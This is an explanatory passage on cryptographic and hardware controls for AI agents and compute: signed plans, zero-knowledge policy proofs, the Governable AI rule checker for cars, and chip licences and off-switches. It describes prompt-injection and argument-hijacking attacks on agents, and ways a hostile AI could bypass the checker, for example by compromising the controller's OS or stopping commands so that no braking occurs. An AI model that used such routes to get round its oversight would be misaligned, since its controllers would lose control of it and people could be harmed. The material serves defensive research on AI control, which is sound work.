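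The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates for shopping. As *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes it, the user can sign an open mandate that sets limits, and the agent then signs a closed mandate for one purchase within those limits. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that merchants control text the agent reads while ranking their offers. A merchant could therefore influence which offer the agent chooses, and every signature would still be valid. The release agent has the same problem with any action its mandate allows without fresh approval.

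### A signed plan that opens one step at a time

A mandate lists permitted actions but leaves their order to the agent. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, propose Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), in which a person signs a complete plan before the agent starts. Each step has a template T that names the tool and limits its arguments, the details of the call. A hash links each step to the next:

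Bₖ = Tₖ ‖ 0
Bᵢ = Tᵢ ‖ H(Bᵢ₊₁), for i = k − 1, …, 1
head = H(B₁) ‖ k ‖ Sign(sk, H(B₁) ‖ k)

Here k is the number of blocks, sk is the person's private key, and ‖ joins two values. The 0 stands for a string of zeros that marks the end. The person builds the chain backwards from the last step and signs only the head.

In a toy version with two-digit codes, the steps are testing (12), building (34) and publishing (56), and the hash is the remainder after division by 97. The publishing block is 5600, whose hash is 71. The building block is therefore 3471, whose hash is 76, and the testing block is 1276, whose hash is 15. The manager signs the 15 and the number of steps, 3. If the agent tries to publish straight after testing, the controlling program rejects the step because the publishing block's hash is 71, not the 76 recorded in the testing block. The toy version leaves out NCS's first block,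 which only describes the whole task.

The controlling program first checks the signature on the head. It then checks one block's hash, releases that step's template, and runs the agent's tool call only if the call fits the template. Some arguments, such as web addresses, must match exactly, but the order of a list of recipients may not matter. The next step cannot begin until the current one has run.

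Weng and colleagues tested which parts of the system are necessary. When the system checked only the signature on the head, it accepted reordered, altered and added steps. The hash chain detected the tampering, but only the full system, which also compares each call with its template, reliably stopped the unauthorized calls.

On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, the full system produced these results:

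| Model | Successful attacks, without → with NCS | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |

The remaining 8.3 percent came from a test in which the attacker only wanted the agent to mention a certain hotel. NCS controls tool calls, so it does not prevent such mentions. All the percentages in the table fit a sample of 36 cases, so a difference of 5.6 points would be only two cases.

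Weng and colleagues also built 85 cases of argument hijacking, in which the attacker changes the details of a tool call but not which tool is used. For example, the agent should pay $85 to a utility company, but the attacker plants text instructing it to send $500 to someone else. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 51.8 percent of cases on DeepSeek-Chat, 100 percent on GPT-4o-mini and 9.4 percent on GPT-5 Reasoning. NCS reduced all three rates to zero. The low rate for GPT-5 Reasoning is misleading because the model made a valid tool call in only 12 cases, and 8 of those calls were hijacked.

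The loss in performance is clearer on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work such as filling in employment forms. Without an attack, the unprotected agent fully completed 5 of 30 tasks, compared with 4 under NCS. Its average score for partly completed work was 32.8 percent, compared with 26.9 percent under NCS. When the researchers planted instructions in the files, the unprotected agent followed them in 6 tasks and fully completed 1, while the agent under NCS followed none and fully completed 4.

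As with registered hashes, the zero attack success rates largely follow from the design. Progent, an earlier system that checks calls against rules without a signed plan, also stopped every attack when the researchers compared the two on the Kimi 2.6 model. Most of the protection in these benchmarks therefore seems to come from a fixed check outside the model. The signatures matter when an attacker can alter the plan itself.

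NCS explicitly excludes open-ended agents, including coding assistants. It cannot cover the release agent's search for a bug, because nobody can list the necessary steps beforehand. It could cover the routine final steps of a release, with a pause for the manager to review the package before publishing.

### Proving that a request satisfies a private policy

A policy may depend on facts that the company does not want to show the verifier. Suppose an outside organisation runs the registry, and the policy allows an urgent release only if it fixes a serious security flaw. Describing the flaw to the registry could help attackers exploit it before customers have updated.

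Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The registry would see the public statement

x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)

where id identifies the agent, h_q and h_c are hashes of the request and its context, and pid identifies the version of the policy. The nonce n and the time t prevent reuse. The agent keeps the private values

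w = (sk, ρ, a, q, c)

which are its secret key, a random number, its private attributes, the full request and the full context. The proof shows that the agent knows values for which four conditions hold:

- Commit(sk, ρ) = id, so the secret belongs to this agent.
- H(q) = h_q, so the proof applies to this request.
- H(c) = h_c, so it applies in this context.
- P(a, q, c) = 1, so the request satisfies the policy P.

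Without the second condition, the agent could prove that a harmless request satisfies the policy and attach the proof to a harmful one. The conditions do not require anyone to vouch for the private attributes. If the agent can enter "serious flaw" itself, it can prove that a made-up fact satisfies the policy. The policy needs a further check, such as a security team's signature on the report.

The proof of concept implements only part of this. It binds the proof to the agent and a hash of the agent's plan, and it checks a policy built into the program. It leaves out the context and does not include the policy's version in the public statement. On a desktop computer, preparing the private values took an average of 62 milliseconds, making the proof 352 milliseconds, and checking it 309 milliseconds. These averages come from 20 runs and include the time to start the software. The proof was 805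 bytes. A delay of under a second hardly matters for a release, but would add up if an agent had to prove every tool call.

Changing the policy's logic means rebuilding the proof system, whose security depends on an initial set-up that users have to trust. Nobody has independently audited the prototype. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández also stress that a proof about a request does not show that the system later carried out the same request. The last step of the Agent Authenticator example has the same gap, which the registry can close for publishing by hashing the file it receives.

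### Exact approval and freedom of action

The more exactly someone approves an action beforehand, the stronger the guarantee and the less the agent can decide for itself.

| What someone approves beforehand | What the agent can still decide | What a misled agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| One file, by its hash | When to submit it | Submit that file at a bad moment |
| A signed plan (Weng and colleagues) | Details that the templates leave open | Fill in those details badly |
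| A policy (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández) | Any request that satisfies it | Make a harmful request that the policy allows |
| A mandate (Ganesan) | Any routine action on the list | Misuse the permitted services until the mandate expires |
| A macaroon for one package and one hour | The package's contents | Publish a version with a backdoor before the hour is over |

How these designs rank depends on what people write into each one. A macaroon with a package's hash as a caveat is as exact as a registered hash, and a plan with loose templates may restrict the agent less than a strict policy does.

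Ganesan's fresh approval partly avoids the trade-off, because the agent works freely and the manager approves the exact result at the end. The manager has to spend time on every approval, so the method suits publishing better than saving a file. Giving the release agent a broad mandate for drafting and requiring fresh approval for each publication would preserve most of its usefulness. The company could add a signed plan for the last few steps if they are the same every time.

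### Using an approval twice

To block replays, the verifier has to remember what it has already accepted. In Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's design, the verifier accepts a request only if

n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

where N is the list of nonces already used. With a window of ten minutes, the registry can delete nonces from its list once they are too old to pass the time check. The nonce has to be part of the proven statement, because otherwise an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof.

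NCS's signed head contains only a hash and the number of blocks, with no nonce or expiry date. Unless the templates include a date or the system records which plans it has run, someone could submit last month's plan again. The macaroon in the toy example also works any number of times until 15:00. AP2's mandates expire, but agents use them without the user present, so *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) adds checks against replay at the time of use, including a single-use nonce.

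A narrowed permission can still be used more than once. If the release agent may publish once and passes that right to two helpers, each helper holds a valid token. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that the tokens alone are not enough to determine which helper may publish. The registry has to keep a single count of uses. If it runs on several servers, they must share that count, or two of them may each accept a request.

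### Taking an approval back

Suppose the manager notices at 14:20 that the package contains a bug, but the agent's macaroon is valid until 15:00. The registry can disable the macaroon by deleting its root key, but this also disables every other macaroon derived from that key. To block the agent's macaroon alone, the registry needs a list of revoked tokens, or the macaroon needs a caveat that requires recent confirmation from another service. Birgisson and colleagues recommend such confirmations and very short lifetimes, since creating a macaroon takes so little computation that it can be replaced every few seconds.

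In Ganesan's design, the agent's key stops working if the mandate expires, an administrator revokes it, the hardware fails a new attestation check, or someone breaks the chain of action records. A revocation at the company's login service also destroys the key. These safeguards depend on notice reaching the registry in time, and they can't recall a package that customers have already downloaded.

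A credential that expires stops working even if nobody notices a problem. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, offers "trusted publishing", in which an approved build service proves its identity and receives an upload token that lasts 15 minutes. PyPI's ordinary tokens last until someone revokes them. GitGuardian found 62 leaked PyPI tokens that still worked, including 9 that had been public since 2021, although GitHub has scanned for such leaks since 2023. The 62 tokens gave access to 125 live projects, and PyPI revoked them all after GitGuardian reported them.

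An agent that has taken over the build job can keep requesting new tokens, so a 15-minute limit on each token does not stop it. PyPI warns that a weakness in the build process can be as bad as a stolen credential.

### Approving without looking

People can be careless about the limits as well as individual requests. PyPI's upload tokens are macaroons, and users can limit them to one project. Of the 3,714 leaked tokens GitGuardian analysed, about three quarters had no such limit. This suggests that many people do not narrow a permission even when they can, although leaked tokens may come from less careful users than average.

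A mistake in a mandate also does more damage than mistakenly approving one package. If the manager accidentally leaves publishing off the list of actions that need fresh approval, the agent can publish any number of times until the mandate expires.

Ganesan tries to prevent careless approvals by requesting signatures only for actions listed in the mandate and by showing the person exactly what they are signing. Ganesan acknowledges that nobody has yet studied whether people would read these requests carefully. Careful reading would not be enough for a software release, because the request for a package with a backdoor would look just as ordinary. The manager still needs a review of the source code and a reproducible build, as they do when registering a package's hash.

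## A signed rule checker between the AI and the machine it controls

A release manager can approve a package before the agent publishes it, but nobody can approve every steering movement of a self-driving car, because the car may correct its course many times a second and a person needs at least a tenth of a second to react. People can instead approve a set of rules in advance and have a program check each command against them. The AI must not be able to change the rules, replace the program or bypass it.

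### Hardware that runs only proved code

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes an ambitious version of this idea. Powerful hardware would refuse to run any program that lacks a proof that it meets a specification, an exact description of what the program must and must not do. The proof is detailed enough for a computer to check every step. Programs that come with such proofs are known as proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s.

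A provable contract is secure hardware that checks whether an action complies with a specification before it happens. It might check a signature, a zero-knowledge proof or a program's proof. Provably compliant hardware is a device governed by such a contract. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples are a lock that opens only with the right key, a plane that won't fly into buildings, and a GPU that won't run code without a proof. Another contract would control changes to the others, for instance by requiring a vote.

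People would write the specification, and an AI would write the program and the proof. The AI would not need to be trusted, because a small checking program would reject a faulty proof. Checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can require an enormous search. One checker for general mathematics is only 300 lines long.

Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. But a violation can exist without anyone being able to find it. For example, a valid signature exists for every malicious package, and the registry is safe only because computing that signature without the key would take too long. Provable contracts that check signatures rely on the same kind of difficulty.

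AI has become much better at writing the proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reported that AI models given only a specification produced a program with a valid proof in 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), the proofs cover 239 entry points and hold only for the stated properties, inputs and assumptions.

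### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics think the specification and the physical world are the harder part. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect.

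In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines require a proof of safety before they operate. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". In a comment published with Dickson's essay, a reader replies that the proposal was narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking a sequence against a list is much easier than predicting its effect on a human body. But the 2023 paper did ask for designs "provably safe for humans", which is the stronger claim that critics dispute.

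A longer reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro. The reply concedes that a proof is only about a model of the world, but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A proof based on that model holds at any temperature below the limit. A monitor can compare measurements with the model and switch to a backup system if they disagree.

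Such monitoring is useful even if the guarantee is real, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests the model. A commenter under the reply goes too far in calling it pointless. The approach depends on whether anyone can write a cautious model that is still useful. That seems feasible for a limit on temperature or steering angle, but much less so for "harmless to people". Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list reliable sensors and tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

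### The parts of Governable AI

Governable AI, which Wang and colleagues proposed in August 2025, puts a much simpler program between the AI and the machine, and requires no proof about the AI. In their main example, a self-driving car, the AI runs on its own computer and has no direct connection to the sensors, steering or brakes. A second computer, the controller, connects to all of these and to the AI.

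The controller contains a TPM and runs Linux, along with a rule enforcement module (REM) that checks the AI's commands. The rules are in a separate file, so traffic regulators can change them without help from programmers. An interpreter in the REM translates the rules from near-ordinary language into a formal language, and a rule engine applies them. The formal language allows no recursion or probabilities, so each rule reduces to something like a decision tree, and testing tools can examine every branch.

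Two other computers, the signing terminals, stay outside the car. One signs rules and the other signs new versions of the REM. Both are always offline, and their operators can leave them off except when signing. To approve a rule file, an official plugs in a USB key. The terminal then computes the file's hash, and a hardware keystore in the USB key signs the hash.

Anyone can then deliver the file and its signature to the car, even over an insecure network. The REM checks the signature with a public key built into it. It also checks the version number, which can stop someone from reinstalling old rules. The controller checks the REM's own signature before starting it, much as secure boot does for an operating system.

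### One steering command

One of Wang and colleagues' rules limits the steering angle according to the car's speed. They do not give a formula, so suppose the maximum angle in degrees is 500 divided by the square of the speed in metres per second, which keeps an ordinary car's sideways acceleration to about a third of gravity. Suppose also that the car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when the AI mistakes a shadow for a motorway exit.

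1. The controller reads the speed and sends it to the AI with the other sensor data.
2. The AI sends the REM the command "turn the wheels 6 degrees to the right".
3. The REM calculates the maximum: 500 ÷ 25² = 0.8 degrees.
4. Since 6 is more than 0.8, the REM changes the command to 0.8 degrees.
5. The REM sends the new command through the steering port, which the operating system closes to every other program.

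At 5 metres per second the maximum is 20 degrees, so the REM would pass on the original command unchanged.

The command carries no signature, so the steering motor would turn the wheels 6 degrees for any program that could reach its port. The signatures protect the REM and its rules, but the controller's operating system, not cryptography, keeps the AI from connecting to the motor. An attacker who found a flaw in that operating system could steer the car without forging a signature.

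The result also depends on the sensors. If the speed sensor wrongly reports 10 metres per second, the REM allows up to 5 degrees. At the car's real speed, that angle would make the tyres lose their grip, even though every signature was valid.

### From the assumptions to the conclusion

Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that only acceptable commands reach the machine. Let c be a command from the AI, s the state of the car and r a set of rules. The function rectify(c, r, s) gives the command that results when the rules are applied, so in the example rectify(6°, r, 25 m/s) = 0.8°. A(s) is the set of acceptable commands in state s. The proof relies on these assumptions:

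- A rule set q exists such that rectify(c, q, s) ∈ A(s) for every command c and every state s.
- The genuine REM calculates rectify without errors.
- Each public key p matches exactly one private key k.
- verify(sign(x, k), p) = x if k and p match, and not otherwise.
- Two different files never have the same hash.

The argument then has four steps. Here m is the module that the controller actually loads.

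1. The controller loads m only if its hash equals the one recovered from the REM's signature, so m = REM.
2. The REM loads r only if its hash equals the one recovered from the rules' signature, so r = q.
3. It follows that m(c, r, s) = rectify(c, q, s).
4. By the first assumption, rectify(c, q, s) ∈ A(s).

The signatures support the first two steps, which establish that the car runs the intended checker with the intended rules, but not step 4, which restates the first assumption. Suppose a regulator types 5,000 instead of 500 in the formula and signs the file. The signature checks still pass, but the maximum at 25 metres per second becomes 8 degrees, so the REM passes on the 6-degree command and the car spins.

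The first assumption, that adequate rules exist, is also too weak for the proof, because step 2 requires the regulators to have found and signed them. Nobody would buy a car with rules that ignored the AI and always stopped the car, but those rules would satisfy the assumption wherever stopping is acceptable.

In some states no command is acceptable. A car moving at 25 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 39 metres to stop. If a wall is 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it whatever the REM does. The rules therefore have to make the car brake earlier, while driving on still looks harmless. Zhu and Wang's deployment agent had the same problem, because a sequence of steps can be unacceptable even if each step is acceptable. The REM's decision logic keeps no memory, so any history that a rule needs must be part of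 the state s.

Step 1 also has a gap. The fourth assumption implies that a signature made with the wrong key never verifies for the message that was signed, but the signature might verify for a different message. In the toy RSA example, 2 was a valid signature on 8 even though nobody had used the private key. The proof needs to assume that signatures are unforgeable as defined by the forgery game. Wang and colleagues mention this property when they discuss signature algorithms but do not use it in the proof. Adding it repairs the step, within the limits of that game.

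### What protects the checker

Wang and colleagues list nine ways to defeat the design, from bugs in the REM to a leaked private key. They trace several of these to the trusted computing platform, meaning the TPM and the software around it. For example, the AI can bypass the REM only by compromising the controller's operating system, which the platform protects. They argue, but do not prove, that the platform also protects itself as long as nobody physically attacks the hardware.

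Signature checks at start-up do not protect the REM once it is running. The AI can send the REM any command, so a flaw in the code that reads commands would be an obvious target. Wang and colleagues expect developers to remove every such flaw through exhaustive testing and formal verification. This is plausible for a small rule engine, but less so for the Linux kernel underneath it, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

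Recent findings weaken the claim about the platform. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that AI code review found a flaw in the firmware update process of Caliptra, the open-source root of trust. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Governable AI does not depend on Caliptra, but the case shows that a root of trust can have a serious code flaw that an AI can find without touching the hardware.

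### Small maps and blocked files

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to plan routes on square grids in which some cells were road and others impassable. Wang and colleagues generated 10 random maps of each grid size and compared the model's success with and without the REM.

| Size of map | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with the REM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
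| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model tried to leave the road, the REM rejected the move, returned an explanation of the violation and let the model try again until it chose a permitted square. Much of the improvement may therefore come from feedback and extra attempts. On a map this small, even a program that picked permitted moves at random would eventually reach the destination if a route existed and the number of moves was unlimited.

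The maps also leave out most of what makes driving difficult. The REM had an exact record of which squares were road, nothing else moved, and the model could take as long as it needed. A car travelling at 25 metres per second would cover 25 metres if its AI took one second to try again. The experiment also did not include a capable adversary. GPT-4o-mini was making ordinary planning mistakes, so the results provide almost no evidence about how the REM would perform against the superhuman attacker in the threat model.

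Other tests checked whether the REM was protected against file tampering. Linux refused to run the REM's program file after the researchers altered it, and refused to open an altered rule file. These results show that existing file-integrity tools block altered files as intended, but the tests did not include an attack on the REM while it was running.

In the bypass test, a "malicious" program on the controller tried to open the port that controls the machine, and Linux blocked it. The block uses eBPF, which adds small programs to the Linux kernel. The added program checks the name of the requested file and lets only the REM's process open a file with the port's name. However, someone with administrator rights on Linux can normally give the same device a second name, which the published code would not recognise. To do this, the AI would first have to break into the controller, but the design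 is meant to withstand an attacker of unlimited intelligence. Help Net Security also reports that AI found a new flaw in the kernel component that checks eBPF programs, though the flaw is not known to defeat this block.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

If the registry refuses a package, customers keep the old version. The delay may matter if the new version fixes a security hole, but refusing is usually the safer choice. In a moving car, though, refusing a command can cause a crash.

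When the REM rejects a command, the rules can supply a safe alternative, as with the steering limit, or replace the command with a "no-operation", an instruction to do nothing. The proof also treats an AI that sends no command as having sent a no-operation. The first assumption requires the rules to turn a no-operation into an acceptable command in every state. For example, if a lorry has stopped ahead and the AI sends nothing, the rules must produce a braking command.

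The prototype does not do this. Its REM checks the rules only when a command arrives, and it never forwards a no-operation to the machine. A hostile AI could hit the lorry without breaking a signature or finding a flaw in Linux, because if it stopped sending commands, the REM would not apply the brakes.

To close this gap, the REM could run on a timer and brake if no command arrives in time. If it waits half a second at 25 metres per second, the car travels 12.5 metres before it starts to brake, so it needs about 52 metres to stop instead of 39. Braking is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing or in front of a lorry that is following too closely. The steering limit can also do harm. At 25 metres per second on a dry road, the tyres could hold a turn of roughly 2 degrees, and the driver of an ordinary car might need such a turn to avoid a pedestrian, but the REM would allow only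 0.8 degrees.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a more careful arrangement, in which a simple backup controller stands by while the AI drives a car. Before each step the AI takes, a checker works out whether the backup could still bring the car to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over. The checker only needs to look a short time ahead because it does not have to show that the AI's whole plan is safe.

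In the example, the AI would be allowed to move the car closer to the lorry only if the next step left at least 39 metres between them. The backup would then brake in time even if the AI stopped sending commands. This would also keep the car from reaching a state where a crash is unavoidable, if the lorry is visible early enough. But the backup has to recognise lorries, railway crossings and pedestrians without relying on the AI, so it would be a much larger program than the one that limits the steering angle, and much harder to verify.

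Protection against tampering raises the same question. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that hardware should erase its keys or disable itself if someone tampers with it, but they acknowledge that attackers could exploit this to disable a device. That would be a nuisance in a parked car but dangerous in a car on a motorway, which still needs working brakes.

### Holding an act until a second check

*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft from September 2026, proposes a related design for AI agents. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and this one is an individual inventor's proposal, not a standard. Das has patent applications pending on parts of the design.

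Suppose an agent proposes a $50 refund. Two components must accept the refund before it takes effect. The first, which would run in secure hardware such as a TEE, checks the request against the policy and issues an authorization tied to the request's hash, its destination and an expiry time. The second, called the finality sink, sits where the effect would occur, such as the payment interface. It checks the authorization and marks it as used before making the payment. A thief who copies the authorization cannot use it without a separate key.

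Governable AI signs the checker and the rules, whereas Das's design requires authorization for each act. If a car's steering motor contained a finality sink, it would reject a 6-degree turn that lacked cryptographic authorization, even if the command came from a program that had reached the motor's port. Neither check would catch a mistake in the policy itself.

Das's sample code passed all 58 of its tests. In one, only one of 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same authorization succeeded. The full sequence of checks took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, but in ordinary Python on one computer, without secure hardware or a network. Das suggests 1 to 20 milliseconds for checks in protected hardware. A car that sent 50 steering commands a second would have 20 milliseconds for each, so a check at the slow end of that range would take all of it.

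The draft requires the system to block any act whose authorization it cannot verify, including after a timeout or a network failure. If the act is a refund, the customer waits. But Das also intends the design for actuators, the parts that move a machine. The system would block a brake command if its authorization arrived late, so a car built this way would need brakes that can act without authorization.

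## Chips and models that will not run without a key

A rule checker such as Governable AI's controls what an AI does with a machine but does not stop the AI from running. Keys can also control the computation itself. A chip can stop working when its licence runs out, a model's owner can encrypt the weights and release the key for a day at a time, and a computer can run a model without being able to read the data it processes.

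Chip licensing is mainly meant as a tool for governments. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which are harder to copy or hide than software. The United States restricts exports of these chips, but officials have trouble tracking them after they are sold. If every chip needed a current licence, a smuggled one would soon stop working.

### A licence for one chip

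The US think tank CNAS (2024) suggested that firmware updates could add an early form of operating licence to exported chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a way to do this. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identifier, a licence number and a quota of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor.

1. The owner sends the chip's identifier to the regulator, which signs a licence for that chip.
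2. The chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of its firmware. It also checks that the identifier is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily change. It adds the quota to a meter, which falls by one with every cycle.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner loads a new licence.

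Suppose chip 5208 runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second and has used licences up to number 41. Each new licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, the quota in Petrie's example, so it lasts just under seven days.

| Event | Highest licence used | Cycles left (trillions) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner loads licence 42 | 42 | 1,000 | The chip runs |
| Three days pass | 42 | 559 | The chip runs |
| The power fails and returns | 42 | 0 | The chip waits for a licence |
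| The owner loads licence 42 again | 42 | 0 | The chip rejects a used number |
| The owner loads licence 43 for chip 5209 | 42 | 0 | The chip rejects the wrong identifier |
| The owner loads licence 43 for chip 5208 | 43 | 1,000 | The chip runs |
| Almost seven days pass | 43 | 0 | The chip stops |

The owner loses 559 trillion cycles in the power failure. The chip could prevent this loss only by storing the meter in memory that the owner cannot overwrite, because otherwise the owner could keep restoring a full meter.

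Some versions slow the chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords that allow a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. In a scheme from RAND, an unlicensed chip would run at 1 percent of its normal performance.

Licences have to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. If licences expire, an owner who blocks the regulator's messages also blocks the next licence, and the chip stops when the current one runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

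But owners could stockpile licences. Ten unused licences would keep chip 5208 running for 68 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more only after receiving a signed report from the chip showing that it has used its old ones.

Storage is another constraint. The safest place to record used licences is in fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare ones. If each licence burns one fuse and the chip has 100, each licence must last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

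### Thousands of switches on one chip

Public documents suggest that NVIDIA's H100 already has the signed firmware, rollback protection and secure memory that the firmware design needs. But an attacker with the right equipment might disable the single licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into future chips.

Each check is a small circuit called a security block, which controls a function the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. The block generates a nonce, and the regulator signs a licence for that nonce. A valid licence raises the block's usage allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

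Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks also contain no secret to steal, because they check signatures with a public key that is part of the circuit.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 transistors may be too few once designers add protection against side channels and voltage glitches that cause errors. Side channels matter less for these blocks, since checking a signature uses no secret, but an attacker could still try to use a glitch to make a block accept an invalid licence.

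Petrie would also include some blocks that use no cryptography, in case someone breaks the signature method. Such a block shares 10,000 random secret bits with the regulator, and each monthly licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying them all takes just over a year.

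Petrie, Aarne and colleagues take a different approach, called flexHEG. A separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, and a tamper-proof enclosure protects both. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it erases the keys inside and can disable the chip permanently. All data going in and out of the chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor can enforce more detailed rules than a usage quota.

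### Training runs that need several signatures

One such rule would let chips do ordinary work freely but require approval for large training runs. A developer could describe the planned run in a file and ask several governments to sign the file's hash. The guarantee processors would count the run's computation and stop it at a set threshold unless they had enough valid signatures.

The number of signatures required determines how many keyholders it takes to permit a run and how many it takes to block one. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can block a run. If only one must sign, any government can permit a run that the other four oppose. If three must sign, it takes three governments to permit a run and three to block it.

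A developer might try to stay below the threshold by splitting a run into parts. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model, as 58 smaller runs. If the developer later combined the results on licensed chips, the guarantee processors could prevent this by adding up the computation behind each part. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train several specialised networks separately and send each question to the most suitable one. A chip running one of these networks cannot easily detect that the network is part of a larger system.

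*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a simpler "pause button", in which a national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a budget of arithmetic operations and could pause AI development by refusing to renew the budgets. Chips would not need to recognise a training run, but the pause would also stop harmless work.

### Ratings, prototypes and laws

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build a "speculative" one.

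| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Counting computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Remote attestation with cryptographic licences | Near-term using commercial TEEs; requires R&D to resist governments |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

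Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip metering, and that widespread deployment would take another 4 years. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a proof of concept for the firmware design would take 3 months, and a sturdier version 6 months. If several parties must give approval, nobody has settled who would choose the signatories or what happens if one does not respond.

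According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early flexHEG prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, and flexHEG projects received about $4 million that month. By early 2026 the post's author found no active flexHEG projects, although start-ups such as Tamper Sec and Earendil were working on tamper protection. The author estimates that fully tamper-proof chips could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037 if chip makers cooperated and had enough money.

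In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It focuses on where the chips are rather than on disabling them. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

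NVIDIA has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the proposed Chip Security Act explicitly forbids these. The text in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is weaker. It says nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not stop a chip maker from adding one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version that would have required officials to assess whether kill switches or forced slowdowns were needed, and warns that mandatory mechanisms could give attackers new ways in.

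### The power to refuse a licence

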